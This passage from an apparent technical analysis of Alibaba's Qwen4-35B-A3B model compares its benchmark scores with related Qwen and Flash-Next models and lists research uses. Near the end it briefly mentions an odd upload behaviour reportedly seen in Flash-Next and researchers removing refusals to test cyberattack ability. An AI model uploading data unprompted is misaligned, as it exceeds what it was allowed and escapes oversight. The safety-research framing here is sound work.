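Alibaba published scores on 12 tests. Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten of them, 智东西 reports, while using about a ninth as many parameters per token. But it needs more memory than the older model, so someone who has a small graphics card and doesn't mind slower output may still prefer Qwen3.8-27B.

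The new model beat Flash-Next on six tests, including ones for software engineering, medical reasoning and video understanding, and lost on six. In a passage that らぼまる quotes, *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) calls the two models comparable. That is a little generous, because the new model scored 16.1 on the coding test FrontierCode and Flash-Next scored 27.1. The new model hardly improved on Qwen3.8-27B there, which has 15 percent in Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

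The independent index agrees with this picture. At the highest reasoning setting, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 24.7, which Artificial Analysis rounds to 25. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 and Flash-Next 28.5. (The 40 that Flash-Next scored earlier came from an older version of the index.)

智东西 calls the new model the highest-scoring one with fewer than 150 billion parameters. This is true only if the count includes lookup tables and drafting modules. Flash-Next scored higher, and it has about 180 billion parameters with those included but a headline count of 125 billion. Counted the same way, the new model has 57 billion parameters rather than 35 billion.

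Qwen4-Max scored 43, 18 points more than the small model, but on version 5.0.1 of the index rather than 5.0.2. Scores can change a lot between versions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and 20 on version 5. The difference between 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 seems much smaller, since the September update of Qwen3.8-Max scored 34 in both the November comparison and the newer listing. Scores also drift by about a point. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 59 in mid-November. The flagship is clearly stronger, but the gap may not be exactly 18 points, and scoring 25 to the flagship's 43 doesn't mean that the small model can do 58 percent of its work.

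Alibaba's own coding results suggest the gap between the two models varies a lot by task. On DeepSWE v1.1, Unsloth lists 61.8 for the small model, compared with 75.7 for the flagship. On Terminal-Bench, the small model scored 21.2 on version 4.1 and the flagship scored 48.5 on version 4.0, so the difference between these scores is not a reliable measure of the gap.

### What outsiders can learn about the Qwen4 design

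Researchers could already examine most of this architecture in Flash-Next. The new model is a finished Qwen4 model, and it's small enough for a university group to run on one good processor.

It has already made one inference about Qwen4-Max more plausible. InsiderLLM gives the size of the compressed n-gram table as 11.52 gigabytes. The format uses 4.5 bits per number, so the table holds

11.52 billion × 8 / 4.5 = 20.48 billion numbers,

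which is exactly 10 million entries of 2,048 numbers each. Flash-Next has 20 million entries, so a table of 40 million in the flagship would fit the pattern, though that figure still rests on a guess about the length of its vectors.

The QSA layers also use the same block size and token budget as those in Flash-Next, so Alibaba may have kept these settings throughout the family.

Researchers can now repeat the long-text tests on a model with a native window of a million tokens. If it holds up better than Flash-Next beyond 256,000 tokens, Flash-Next probably needed training on longer texts. Researchers can also disable the table or one of the four residual branches and see which abilities get worse.

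Safety researchers can look for the odd upload that Cohere saw in Flash-Next. At 2,660 tokens per second, one H200 would take a little over five hours to generate 100,000 responses of 500 tokens, plus the time to process the prompts. Researchers would need several days to look for an event that happens less than once in 100,000 calls. If the same behavior turned up, it would suggest that the two models share training material.

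The model can also be fine-tuned on two H200s, according to PyTorchKR, which describes a Hugging Face example that trained a small add-on for sorting security alerts. On 12 tasks kept out of training, the original model passed four, a version with 50 training updates passed six, and one with 100 updates passed three. With so few tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance, so the example shows that the training is possible but not that it helps.

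None of this can replace access to Qwen4-Max. The flagship has about 24 times as many active parameters and 69 times as many in its main model, and some skills may appear only at that scale. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. If researchers remove the small model's refusals and it still can't break into a test system, the reason may be Alibaba's data filter or the model's size. The two models also may not have been trained on the same filtered data. Their practice environments and safety training may also differ, so bad behavior in one may not appear in the other.

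### What may come next

Alibaba does not appear to have announced any further sizes, but it promised several models in November, so more should follow. On 6 December, PyTorchKR found only Qwen4-35B-A3B, in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, in Qwen's official Qwen4 collection on Hugging Face.

The model's page received about 2,440 likes within days, but the model isn't the open flagship some people wanted. The largest Qwen model they can download is still Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the text-only model from August. The largest downloadable one with the new architecture is Flash-Next.
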